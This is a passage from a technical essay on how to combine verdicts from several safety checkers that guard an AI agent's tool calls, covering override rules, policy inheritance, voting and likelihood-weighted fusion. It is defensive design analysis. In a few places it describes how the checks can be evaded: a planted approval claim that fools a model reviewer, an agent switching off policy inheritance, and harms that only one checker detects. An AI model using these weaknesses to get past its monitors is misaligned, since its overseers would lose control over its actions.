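However, the protection depends on the rule's name. If the developers call their rule "allow-dev-delete" instead, the draft's merge procedure keeps both rules because their names differ, and sorts all rules by priority. The permission, at 300, comes before the ban, at 200, so the first match allows the deletion. Another clause of the draft requires a deny from any source to block the action, which is deny-overrides and gives the opposite result to the default strategy here. In a separate tutorial on policy composition, Microsoft loads a three-tier policy with deny-overrides switched on. Under that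 setting, the deletion would stay blocked even if the developers renamed their rule.

A child file can also switch inheritance off, which excludes every policy above it. In an example from *Proposal*, the design document for the folder feature (Siddique, 2026), the root file forbids shell commands with priority 1000, but a sandbox folder switches inheritance off and allows every tool call with priority 1. Shell commands in the sandbox are therefore allowed. A company may want this for an isolated sandbox, but it means that a root-level ban applies only to folders whose owners leave inheritance on. A coding agent that can write files might switch inheritance off itself, unless another control protects the policy files.

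This gap seems to come from the mix of systems Siddique based the design on. In ESLint, a tool that checks code for errors and style, the nearest configuration file wins and can turn off inheritance from the files above it. In Azure Policy, Microsoft's rule system for cloud resources, a lower level can't loosen a denial set at a higher level. The folder feature treats denials as Azure Policy does, but its switch for inheritance comes from ESLint.

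Microsoft has since started to replace the engine's policy layer. In June 2026, it announced that the toolkit's next version would adopt the Agent Control Specification as its policy language, and *Tutorial 55* describes this as the policy layer of version 5.0, in public preview. According to the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the toolkit still finds and merges folder policies, but it does so before the engine runs. Each checkpoint in the agent's loop then uses a single policy, written in, for example, Cedar or Rego, a general-purpose policy language. How rules within that policy override one another depends on its language and author.

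### One mistaken permit is enough

Under permit-overrides, a harmful action gets through if any checker permits it. Missed harms therefore add up in the way that false blocks do under deny-overrides. If checker i permits a harmful action with probability mᵢ and the checkers' errors are independent, the missed-harm rate of the whole set is

1 − ∏(1 − mᵢ).

If four checkers each permit 1% of harmful actions and a fifth permits 40%, together they let 42.4% through. The four good checkers can't make up for the bad one, because their denials don't count once it has permitted an action.

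Specialized checkers make this problem worse. If an agent tries to email the wrong file because of a misunderstanding, a prompt-injection classifier correctly gives the conversation a low score, since nobody planted an instruction. But if a low score counts as a permit, permit-overrides allows the email regardless of what the other checkers found.

An attacker needs to fool only the checker that is easiest to fool. A model reviewer that reads the whole conversation also reads any planted sentence claiming that a manager has approved the export. If the reviewer accepts that claim and can override the export ban, the export goes ahead as if a manager had approved it.

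### The email in a different order

The credential scanner isn't applicable to the email with the customer list, so under first-applicable, whichever of the other four checkers comes first determines the result.

| First of the four | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partner-email rule | Permit | Allow |
| Prompt-injection classifier | Permit | Allow |
| Model reviewer | Deny | Block |
| Export rule | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

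Five checkers can be ordered in 120 ways. For this email, 60 of those orders lead to "allow", 30 to "block" and 30 to "indeterminate". Moving the export rule up one place from its original position changes the result from "allow" to "indeterminate". If the approval field had been present but empty, the same move would have blocked the email.

A classifier that turns every score into a permit or a deny never returns "not applicable", and neither does a model reviewer that has to reply yes or no, so a first-applicable chain can't reach any checker below them. Chainlink's *Policy Ordering and Composition* describes a chain that avoids this with three outcomes. "Reject" and "allow" end the evaluation, while "continue" means that the check found no problem and leaves the decision to later policies. A classifier could return a deny for high scores and "continue" for all others.

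### Shadowed rules in firewalls

Written rules can also make one another unreachable. In *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) identified five kinds of anomaly in the rules of a single firewall. The examples in the table translate these anomalies into email rules for an agent.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
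| Shadowing | An earlier rule with the opposite action matches everything that the later rule matches | "Permit email to partners", then "deny customer data to partners" |
| Generalization | The later rule has the opposite action and matches everything that the earlier rule matches, and more | "Deny customer data to partners", then "permit email to partners" |
| Correlation | Two rules with opposite actions each match some, but not all, of what the other matches | "Permit email to partners" and "deny email with customer data" |
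| Redundancy | Another rule already takes the same action, so removing this one changes nothing | "Permit email to partners" and "permit invoices to partners" |
| Irrelevance | The rule can't match anything that passes through this firewall | A rule about a mail tool that the agent doesn't have |

Shadowing is a critical error because the later rule never takes effect. Al-Shaer and colleagues also classify redundancy as an error because redundant rules slow the firewall down, even though they don't change any decision. Generalization and correlation only produce a warning. Generalization is the normal way to write an exception, with the narrow rule first. Swapping the two rules turns it into shadowing, as the first two examples in the table show.

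To see how often such anomalies occur, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules for a given set of security requirements. The administrators wrote about 40 rules on average in an exercise with a single firewall, and about 90 in one with a network of three firewalls. The researchers measured anomalies as a percentage of the rules.

| Administrator's experience | Single firewall | Three firewalls |
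|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

For an expert with a single firewall, 8% is about three anomalies in 40 rules. These figures include redundant rules, which were common at every level of experience, so they are not rates of security holes. The differences between the groups are also rough, because there were only 12 participants. Still, the researchers' software found many anomalies in real university and company firewalls that people had missed when reading the rules.

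The higher figures for three firewalls include conflicts between firewalls. A packet has to pass every firewall on its route, so first-applicable decides within each list and deny-overrides combines the lists. An upstream firewall can make a downstream permission useless by blocking the traffic before it arrives. Agent systems can have the same structure. Microsoft's draft, for example, lets developers chain several interceptors in front of a tool, and all of them must allow the call.

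Priorities don't prevent shadowing. Microsoft's tutorial includes a "strict" policy for production use that denies by default but has a rule with priority 50 that permits and logs every call to a named tool. Any tool call that the higher-priority rules don't stop matches this logging rule, so the default never applies to it. The policy would allow a call to a deletion tool that no rule mentions, as long as the agent stays within the limits on tokens, number of calls and confidence. Deny-overrides would allow this call too, because the logging rule counts as a permit. But under first match, even an explicit ban on the deletion tool would have no effect if its priority were below 50.

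### Finding shadowed rules by static analysis

Software can find shadowed rules before anyone relies on them. Al-Shaer and colleagues built a tool that arranges the rules in a tree. Each level stands for a field, such as the protocol or the destination address, each branch for a value of that field, and each path from root to leaf is one rule. If the paths of two rules coincide, the tool compares their order and actions and reports the type of anomaly. In the worst case, it took about 240 milliseconds to analyze 90 rules on a 400 MHz processor, which was slow even then. Analyzing a network with 13 firewalls took up to three minutes. Commercial software offers this analysis too. ManageEngine's *Rule Management Tab* documents reports on shadowing, correlation, generalization and redundancy.

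Comparing rules in pairs can miss a rule that never applies. Suppose one rule permits refunds under $500, a second permits refunds of $500 or more, and a third denies all refunds. The third rule can never apply, but compared with each of the others separately, it looks like an ordinary generalization. The tool also can't determine which of two conflicting rules the author wanted to take precedence, so Al-Shaer and colleagues left the correction to the administrator.

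For agents, the main limitation of static analysis is that it needs conditions that software can compare. A program can check whether one list of recipients contains another, but it can't work out in advance which conversations a classifier will score below 0.5. The position of classifiers and model reviewers in the list of checks therefore needs testing on recorded actions.

### Overrides from named authorities

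Permit-overrides is dangerous because any permit can override any denial. A company could instead list the authorities who can override each ban, and allow a denied action only if, for each denial, someone on that ban's list permits the action. The user-safety team might be on the list for the email ban, and the managers who may release customer data on the list for the export ban. This rule is equivalent to deny-overrides if every list is empty, and to permit-overrides if every list includes every checker.

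In the customer list example, too, perhaps only those managers could override the model reviewer's denials. The permits from the partner-email rule and the classifier would then not be enough to send the email, but a manager's approval would be.

Microsoft applies this idea strictly by protecting parent denials, so an exception has to come from the organization level. This is sensible for a permanent exception but slow in an emergency, when the person who can change the root file may be asleep. NHIMG, an industry site about machine and AI agent identities, advises that emergency exceptions should expire, leave an audit trail and require approval from a higher level.

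The system also has to verify that a permit really comes from someone on the list. For the customer list, it has to look up the manager's approval in a database that the agent can't write to, rather than accept a statement in the conversation that the manager has agreed.

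## Voting: majorities and thresholds

Deny-overrides and permit-overrides both let a single faulty checker decide the outcome. A voting rule counts the verdicts instead, so one wrong verdict often doesn't change the result. Voting also doesn't require a priority order or a list of which checkers can override others.

### Three kinds of majority

Li and colleagues define three majority rules:

- Weak majority is the simple majority of votes cast from the customer-list example: the side with more votes wins.
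- Strong majority permits the action if more than half of all the checkers permit it, and denies it if more than half deny it.
- Super-majority-permit permits the action if more than two thirds of all the checkers permit it, and denies it otherwise.

Weak and strong majority give the same verdict when every checker returns a permit or a deny. They can differ when some checkers abstain, as the results for five checkers show.

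| Verdicts | Weak majority | Strong majority | Super-majority-permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 permits, 1 deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| 3 permits, 2 denies | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| 2 permits, 1 deny, 1 indeterminate, 1 not applicable (the customer-list email) | Permit | Indeterminate | Deny |
| 1 permit, 4 not applicable | Permit | Indeterminate | Deny |
| 1 deny, 4 not applicable | Deny | Indeterminate | Deny |

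Under weak majority, one permit is enough when the other four checkers don't cover the action. Under strong majority, abstentions make it harder for either side to win. Super-majority-permit in effect treats an abstention as a denial. Suppose a company has twelve checkers and four of them apply to a typical email. The agent could never send such an email, because even four permits are only a third of twelve. Requiring two thirds of the votes cast, rather than two thirds of all checkers, would fix this, but then a single permit would again be enough if only one checker applied.

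Strong majority often produces no winner, which leaves the enforcement point to decide. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the work, includes a variant that avoids this by denying an action unless more than half of the checkers permit it.

Voting rules are also harder to build into a policy engine. The 2008 language merged verdicts one at a time and kept only a running result. A running result of "permit" doesn't show how many votes "permit" leads by, so the language couldn't express a majority. The 2009 version added conditions on the number of checkers that returned each outcome. XACML 2.0, which Li and colleagues analyzed, had no voting rule.

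### From one denial to all of them

A k-of-n rule blocks an action if at least k of the n checkers deny it. When every checker either permits or denies, k-of-n rules include most of the rules discussed so far. Deny-overrides is 1-of-n, and permit-overrides is n-of-n, because it blocks only if nobody permits. With five checkers, a simple majority is 3-of-5.

Permit-overrides and n-of-n can give different results when a checker abstains. If the credential scanner abstains because it doesn't apply to a spreadsheet, and the other four checkers deny the email, permit-overrides blocks the email but a 5-of-5 rule allows it, because there are only four denials.

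Suppose each of five checkers denies 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If one checker denies an action with probability p, at least k of the five deny it with probability

Σ C(5, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j checkers out of five. For a harmful action and k = 3, the three terms are:

- exactly three denials: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
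- exactly four denials: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- five denials: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

They add up to 94.2%. The same calculation with p = 0.1 gives the false-block rate.

| Rule | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 (deny-overrides) | 99.97% | 41.0% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3-of-5 (majority) | 94.2% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 73.7% | 0.046% |
| 5-of-5 (permit-overrides) | 32.8% | 0.001% |

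Both 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 have higher detection and fewer false blocks than a single checker. Moving from deny-overrides to 2-of-5 removes four fifths of the false blocks and lowers detection by less than one percentage point. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 is a much worse trade-off, since it lowers detection by 20 points to prevent false blocks that were already rare.

Majority voting also works reasonably well when one checker breaks. If one of the five starts to deny everything, only two of the other four need to deny an action to block it, and the false-block rate rises from 0.86% to 5.2%. Under deny-overrides, it would rise to 100%. If the broken checker permits everything instead, majority voting still blocks 81.9% of harmful actions, whereas permit-overrides would block none.

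### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, the theorem assumes that the voters' chances of being right are independent and that each voter is right with the same probability, which is greater than one half. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the (odd) number of voters, and its probability of being right approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority among five voters is right 68% of the time, and the majority among 101 voters about 98%.

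For safety checks, it matters how one measures "right". If one action in a thousand is harmful, a checker that permits everything is right 99.9% of the time, and a majority vote among such checkers catches nothing. The encyclopedia also describes a version of the theorem that avoids this problem by requiring each voter to be right more than half the time in each state of the world separately. A checker would then have to deny more than half of the harmful actions and permit more than half of the harmless ones.

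Many useful checkers fail this test because they look for only one kind of harm. If five checkers each catch 40% of harmful actions, a majority vote catches only 31.7%, fewer than any one of them catches alone. Deny-overrides would catch 92.2%. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to combine weak detectors, even ones that rarely block harmless actions.

The independence assumption is doubtful too, because voters who never talk to each other still share evidence, and misleading evidence can fool all of them at once. Conditioning on the shared evidence restores independence, but then the competence assumption fails, because there are almost always some misleading cases in which most voters are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two assumptions are hardly ever justified together. It rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible but considers the weaker claim,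 that larger groups do better, to be defensible.

### One approval or every approval

Condorcet's theorem treats the two kinds of error alike. Economists studying how firms select investment projects weighted them separately. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two organizations with two reviewers each. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either reviewer approves it, as under permit-overrides. In a "hierarchy", both must approve it, as under deny-overrides.

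If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². Two of the checkers from the table each permit a harmless action with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.2. As a polyarchy, they would allow 99% of harmless actions and 36% of harmful ones, compared with 81% and 4% as a hierarchy.

The two organizations treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree about it. The choice between them therefore depends on whether projects with a split decision are worth accepting on average. Let α be the share of good projects, x₁ the gain from a good project and x₂ the loss from a bad one. Reviewers approve good projects with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂. The hierarchy does better if

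α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

Suppose one in a thousand of the agent's actions is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the two checkers would disagree on about 17,980 harmless ones and 32 harmful ones. Blocking every action they disagree on is then worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is more than about 560 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true for exporting customer data, but probably not for creating a calendar entry.

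*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees of any size. As the required number of approvals increases, the committee's expected profit rises to a single peak and then falls. A simple majority is optimal when reviewers accept bad projects as often as they reject good ones and an unscreened project breaks even on average. The best rule is stricter than a majority if unscreened projects lose money on average and reviewers accept bad projects more often than they reject good ones. It is more lenient under the opposite conditions.

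The same reasoning determines the best k for the five checkers. Raising k from 2 to 3 affects only actions with exactly two denials. Out of 100,000 actions, these are about 7,280 harmless ones and 5 harmful ones, so 3-of-5 is better than 2-of-5 unless a missed harm costs more than about 1,400 times as much as a false block. Repeating the comparison for each k gives these ranges:

| Best rule | Cost of a missed harm, in false blocks |
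|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | 1.1 to 40 |
| 3-of-5 | 40 to 1,400 |
| 2-of-5 | 1,400 to 51,000 |
| 1-of-5 (deny-overrides) | 51,000 to 1.8 million |

Above 1.8 million, blocking every action would be best, and below 1.1, permit-overrides beats 4-of-5. The exact limits depend on the assumed error rates and independence. But deny-overrides is clearly the best rule here only if a missed harm is very serious. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same two organizations, likewise finds that either one is usually suboptimal.

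Sah and Stiglitz also found that the required number of approvals should rise as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. The required number of denials should therefore rise too. If one missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, the best rules for checkers like these are 2-of-3, 3-of-5, 3-of-7 and 4-of-9. A team that keeps adding checkers under deny-overrides leaves k at 1, so its system becomes stricter even if nobody intended that.

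In the model, a reviewer's error rates are the same under every rule. In practice, a team can raise a classifier's threshold when it gives the classifier a veto, and a person who knows that four others will check the same action may review it less carefully. The model's reviewers also report only a yes or a no, not a score.

### Two out of three in industrial safety

Chemical plants have used voting in shutdown systems for decades. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with three pressure sensors. If at least two of them read 48 bar or higher, the system closes the valves. Engineers write this as 2oo3, for "two out of three".

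Such a system can fail to act when the pressure is too high, which corresponds to a missed harm, or shut the plant down for no reason, which corresponds to a false block. Engineers call the second failure a spurious trip. Let a be the number of false alarms per sensor per year and r the time to repair a sensor, in years. Let b be the yearly rate of hidden failures that stop a sensor from reporting high pressure, and T the time between tests. The table uses Ye's formulas without the terms for failures that affect several sensors at once. The figures in brackets assume a = 0.1, r = 0.01 and bT = 0.01.

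| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | Probability of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | a (one in 10 years) | bT/2 (0.5%) |
| 1oo2 | 2a (one in 5 years) | (bT)²/3 (0.003%) |
| 2oo2 | 2a²r (one in 5,000 years) | bT (1%) |
| 2oo3 | 6a²r (one in about 1,700 years) | (bT)² (0.01%) |

Adding a second sensor improves one column of the table and worsens the other, whichever voting rule the engineers choose. With a third sensor and a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote, both columns are far better than for a single sensor. The vote also tolerates a broken sensor. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a sensor stuck on "shut down" turns 2oo3 into 1oo2, and one stuck on "keep running" turns it into 2oo2. The real gain is smaller than in the table, because shared failures cause most spurious trips in voted systems.

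Spurious trips can reduce safety as well as production. Ye warns that operators who no longer trust a system may bypass it, sometimes permanently, and that every restart is another chance for human error. Similarly, if an agent's checks keep blocking harmless emails, users may switch off the checks or send the emails from a personal account.

### The outvoted specialist

The main objection to letting an agent's checkers vote is that they usually check for different things, whereas the three sensors all measure the same pressure.

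Suppose the agent is about to email a partner company a configuration file that contains a secret access key. The credential scanner finds the key and denies the email. The partner-email rule permits it because the recipient is a partner, and the export rule permits it because the file contains no customer data. The injection classifier permits it because it finds no planted instruction, and the model reviewer permits it because the partner asked for the file. These four checks are all correct about what they check, but a majority vote would permit the email by four to one.

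To put numbers on this, suppose the scanner catches 95% of leaked keys. The other four can't recognize a key, so they deny these emails only as often as they deny harmless ones, which is 10% of the time. If all five err independently, the combined rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Leaked keys blocked |
|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 95% |
| 1-of-5 (deny-overrides) | 96.7% |
| 2-of-5 | 33% |
| 3-of-5 | 5% |

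The 94.2% detection rate for a majority is based on each checker having an 80% chance of catching every harm. For leaked keys, four of the five checkers don't meet Condorcet's competence condition. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a kind of harm that only one checker can detect.

Abstentions solve only part of the problem. A classifier that finds no injection could return "not applicable", which would remove one permit. But the partner-email rule does permit emails to partners, and the export rule doesn't prohibit sending the file. Each checker examines one aspect of the action, but its vote counts towards the decision on the whole action. The scanner could get a larger weight than the others, but a weight large enough to outvote them every time would give it a veto.

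### Votes on clauses and votes on outcomes

Voting can go wrong even when all the checkers answer the same question. Suppose a policy permits exporting customer data only if the recipient needs it for a contracted task and the file contains no more than the task requires. Three model reviewers each judge both clauses.

| Reviewer | Recipient needs the data | File contains no more than necessary | Verdict |
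|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| B | Yes | No | Deny |
| C | No | Yes | Deny |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Deny |

If the reviewers vote on each clause, both pass by two to one and the system permits the export. If they vote on the outcome, the system denies it by two to one. Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both clauses and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

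The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments on linked questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats all voters alike and settles each question in the same way, from the votes on that question alone.

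A designer therefore has to choose whether reviewers vote on clauses or on outcomes, and the choice affects the error rates. Suppose each reviewer judges each clause correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. When an export satisfies both clauses, voting on clauses blocks it 19.7% of the time and voting on outcomes 29.5%. When an export violates one clause, the rates are 90.7% and 93.1%. Voting on outcomes is stricter because a reviewer who wrongly finds a violation of either clause votes to deny the export.

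Voting on clauses also produces an explanation that matches the decision. If the system denies the export, it can tell the agent which clause failed, and the agent can shorten the file and try again. If the reviewers vote on outcomes instead, they may deny the export without a majority finding any one clause violated. But clause voting permits the export above even though two of the three reviewers found a reason to stop it. That is hard to accept where a missed harm would be severe, so the designer might require all three reviewers to agree that each clause is met.

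### Voting within groups of like checkers

The usual way to keep a specialist checker from being outvoted is to let checkers vote only with others that answer the same question. Each group produces one verdict, and deny-overrides combines those verdicts. For example, three model reviewers could vote on whether an email makes sense, while the credential scanner forms its own group and can still block the email by itself.

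Nuclear reactors use voting thresholds to decide when to shut down. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, which covers the reactor protection system (RPS) of Westinghouse plants, lists 16 signals that can shut down a reactor with four coolant loops. A shutdown for high pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls coolant pressure, requires two of four sensors to detect it. A shutdown for high water level there requires two of three. For low coolant flow, two of the three sensors in any one loop are enough.

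The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes how high pressure shuts down a reactor. When one channel measures more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, its relays open, but the reactor keeps running. When a second channel does the same, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core. Normal readings from the flow sensors can't prevent this. The system also monitors many other quantities, so in most accidents at least one other signal would shut the reactor down if the pressure sensors failed.

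With the error rates used above, a two-out-of-three vote among the model reviewers catches 89.6% of the harms they look for and blocks 2.8% of harmless actions. If the scanner, which has a veto, wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, the whole system catches about 95% of leaked keys and blocks 2.9% of harmless actions. If each of the three reviewers also had a veto, the system would block 27.2% of harmless actions.

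Voting within a group helps mainly when the checkers' errors vary, as with model reviewers, and it helps less if the reviewers share a model. Most companies have only one partner-email rule and one credential scanner, and a second copy of a written rule would return the same verdict as the first. Somebody also has to decide which checkers are similar enough to group. Two reviewers with the same instructions aren't doing the same check if only one can read the approval records.

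*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of this kind used at the e-commerce company Shopify. The four model judges labelled training data rather than agents' actions, but they all answered the same question, which was whether a specialized agent should have declined a given request and, if so, why. The researchers first adjusted the judges' instructions on examples that people had labelled. They then accepted a label for declining only if all four judges chose the same reason.

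On 1,202 labelled examples, the four judges together had a precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) of 96.2%, compared with 90.5% for the best single judge. Recall (the share of true cases found) was almost the same, at 89.8% compared with 90.4%. Xie and colleagues recommend requiring fewer judges to agree when finding every case matters more, for example when people will review the results. Using all four judges cost about 20 times as much as using the cheapest one, which was also the most accurate. Xie and colleagues estimate that 10 million live requests a month would cost $1.83 million with all four judges and $90,000 with the cheapest alone.

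## Confidence-weighted combination

Voting gives the model reviewer's denial of the customer-list email the same weight as the injection classifier's permit, even if the reviewer is far more accurate. Confidence-weighted combination weights each verdict based on the checker's error rates. The system adds the weighted verdicts to estimate the probability that the action is harmful, and blocks the action if that probability is too high given how bad it would be to allow a harmful action or block a harmless one.

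### From verdicts to a probability of harm

Suppose n checkers return the verdicts v₁ to vₙ on an action. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of harm, which are the probability that the action is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

P(harmful | v₁ … vₙ) / P(harmless | v₁ … vₙ) = P(harmful) / P(harmless) × P(v₁ … vₙ | harmful) / P(v₁ … vₙ | harmless)

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before any checker has looked at the action. If the checkers err independently of one another, on harmful actions as well as on harmless ones, the last fraction is a product with one factor per checker. Each factor is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the verdict is when the action is harmful than when it is harmless. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

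log-odds of harm = prior log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

Let d be a checker's detection rate, the share of harmful actions that it denies, and f its false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that it denies. A deny adds log(d/f) to the log-odds that the action is harmful, and a permit adds log((1 − d)/(1 − f)). For any useful checker, d is larger than f, so a deny raises the log-odds and a permit lowers them.

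The two terms can differ greatly in size. For example, a narrow checker might catch 30% of harmful actions and wrongly deny one harmless action in a thousand. A denial from it would multiply the odds of harm by 300, but a permit would multiply them by only 0.7. A vote would count both verdicts equally. A checker that doesn't apply to an action adds nothing, as long as it is no more likely to abstain on harmful actions than on harmless ones.

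Independence is a strong assumption, because the sum counts the same evidence twice if two checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the resulting probability of harm, C_miss the cost of a missed harm and C_block the cost of a false block. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper if

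p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block, the system should block any action with more than a 1/51 (2.0%) chance of being harmful. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11 (9.1%). The company can use the same checkers and weights for calendar entries and data exports, and change only how bad it considers each kind of error.

### The email with two informative checkers

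Suppose 1% of the agent's emails that send customer data to partner companies are harmful. The partner-email rule's permit then adds no information, because the 1% already accounts for the recipient being a partner. The credential scanner is not applicable. Suppose also that the approval field is missing equally often for harmful and harmless emails, so the export rule's indeterminate verdict adds no information either.

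That leaves two checkers. The injection classifier has d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, and the model reviewer has d = 0.85 and f = 0.08. With natural logarithms, the sum is:

- prior: log(0.01/0.99) = −4.60
- classifier permits: log(0.40/0.95) = −0.87
- reviewer denies: log(0.85/0.08) = +2.36
- total: −3.10

Log-odds of −3.10 correspond to a probability of 4.3%. The system blocks the email if a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block, and allows it if a missed harm is 10 times as bad. The decision changes at about 22 times.

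Two checkers can return four combinations of verdicts, and each has its own probability of harm. If both permit, it is 0.07%. If only the classifier denies, it is 1.9%, and if both deny, 56%. The best rule for combining these two checkers therefore depends on the costs:

| Cost of a missed harm, in false blocks | Best rule | Harmful emails blocked | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Allow everything | 0% | 0% |
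| 0.8 to 22 | Block if both deny | 51% | 0.4% |
| 22 to 51 | Follow the reviewer | 85% | 8% |
| 51 to 1,440 | Block if either denies | 94% | 12.6% |
| Above 1,440 | Block everything | 100% | 100% |

The second and fourth rows are permit-overrides and deny-overrides. For these checkers, each rule is right over some range of costs, and between those ranges the company should ignore the classifier's verdict.

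The prior matters as much as the verdicts. If only one such email in a thousand were harmful, the same two verdicts would give a 0.45% probability of harm, and the system would allow the email even at a cost ratio of 50.

A company that can't agree on how bad each kind of error is, or on a prior, can set a limit on false blocks instead. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, a test that thresholds the likelihood ratio detects the most. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to guard models. The company would rank the combinations of verdicts by likelihood ratio and block those with the highest ratios until it reached its limit. With a limit of 10%, it would follow the reviewer, which uses eight percentage points. To use the other two, it would have to block a random 43% of the emails that only the classifier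 denies, which few companies would want to explain to their staff.

### Expert weights and sensor fusion

Economists derived this rule while studying how to weigh the advice of several experts. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush looked for the rule that makes a group most likely to choose correctly between two options. If the experts err independently and expert i is right with probability pᵢ, that rule is a weighted majority vote in which expert i has the weight log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*.

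These weights grow quickly as an expert's accuracy approaches 100%. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The first expert outvotes five of the second kind but loses to six.

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, added the prior odds and the costs to the sum as constants, as in the email example. Several familiar rules are special cases of the resulting rule. If all the experts are equally good, the best rule is a k-of-n rule, which is a simple majority if the prior and the costs balance out. If one expert's weight exceeds all the other weights and the constants combined, the best rule is to follow that expert alone. If the constants exceed all the weights combined, the experts' verdicts can't change the decision, as in the first and last rows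 of the table.

Their proof requires every expert to give an answer and to be equally accurate in both situations. The classifier in the email example is right about 95% of harmless emails but only 60% of harmful ones, so it doesn't have a single accuracy. Engineers working on radar and other sensors had the same problem. In 1986, Chair and Varshney derived the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from several sensors, using each sensor's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f. Each yes adds log(d/f) to the total, and each no adds log((1 − d)/(1 − f)). A later paper, *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, adds terms for correlated decisions, and its rule reduces to Chair and Varshney's when all the correlations are zero.

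Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, solved the version of the problem in which the designer fixes the false-alarm rate. They proved that two identical sensors that report only yes or no detect no more than a single sensor does at the same false-alarm rate. Three or more such sensors do detect more than a single one.

They also calculated how much information is lost when a sensor reports only yes or no. In their example, four sensors each detect 95% of targets and raise false alarms 5% of the time. Requiring two of the four to agree gives a detection rate of 99.95% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If the sensors send their raw measurements instead, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and detection is slightly higher. The results are close to those with raw measurements if sensors add one or more bits to the yes or no to show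 how sure they are.

The classifier's score of 0.35 for the customer-list email is raw data of this kind. Suppose 6% of harmful conversations and 2% of harmless ones score between 0.3 and 0.4. The score then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it is evidence of harm even though the classifier permits the email. Using this ratio instead of the permit verdict's ratio of 0.42 raises the probability of harm from 4.3% to 24%, and the system would block the email at either cost ratio.

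### One calculation for each kind of harm

Weighting partly solves the problem of the outvoted specialist. Suppose the credential scanner denies an email with a leaked access key, but the classifier and reviewer permit it. Assume that 1% of emails are harmful and that a tenth of the harmful ones leak a key. As before, the scanner catches 95% of leaked keys, and it wrongly denies 0.1% of emails without one. It therefore catches only 9.6% of all harmful emails, but its deny still multiplies the odds of harm by 96.

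The total is still too low. With permits from the classifier and the reviewer, the rule gives a 6.2% probability of harm. But those two checkers can't recognize a key, so their permits should have no effect here. A separate calculation for leaked keys, with a prior of 0.1% and a likelihood ratio of 950 for the scanner's deny, gives about 49%.

Designers should therefore keep a separate sum for each kind of harm, with separate error rates for each checker. This takes more test data, and some companies will prefer to block any action that leaks a key, regardless of its score.

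### Learning the weights

A team can estimate the weights by running each checker on actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The shares of harmful and harmless actions that the checker denies are the estimates of d and f, respectively. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can instead fit all the weights together, which reduces double counting when checkers overlap.

Harmful cases are harder to find than harmless ones. Estimating a detection rate of 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 harmful cases. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a team would have to label about 60,000 actions from ordinary use to find that many. Most teams will instead use simulated attacks, which show how well the checkers detect the attacks the testers thought of.

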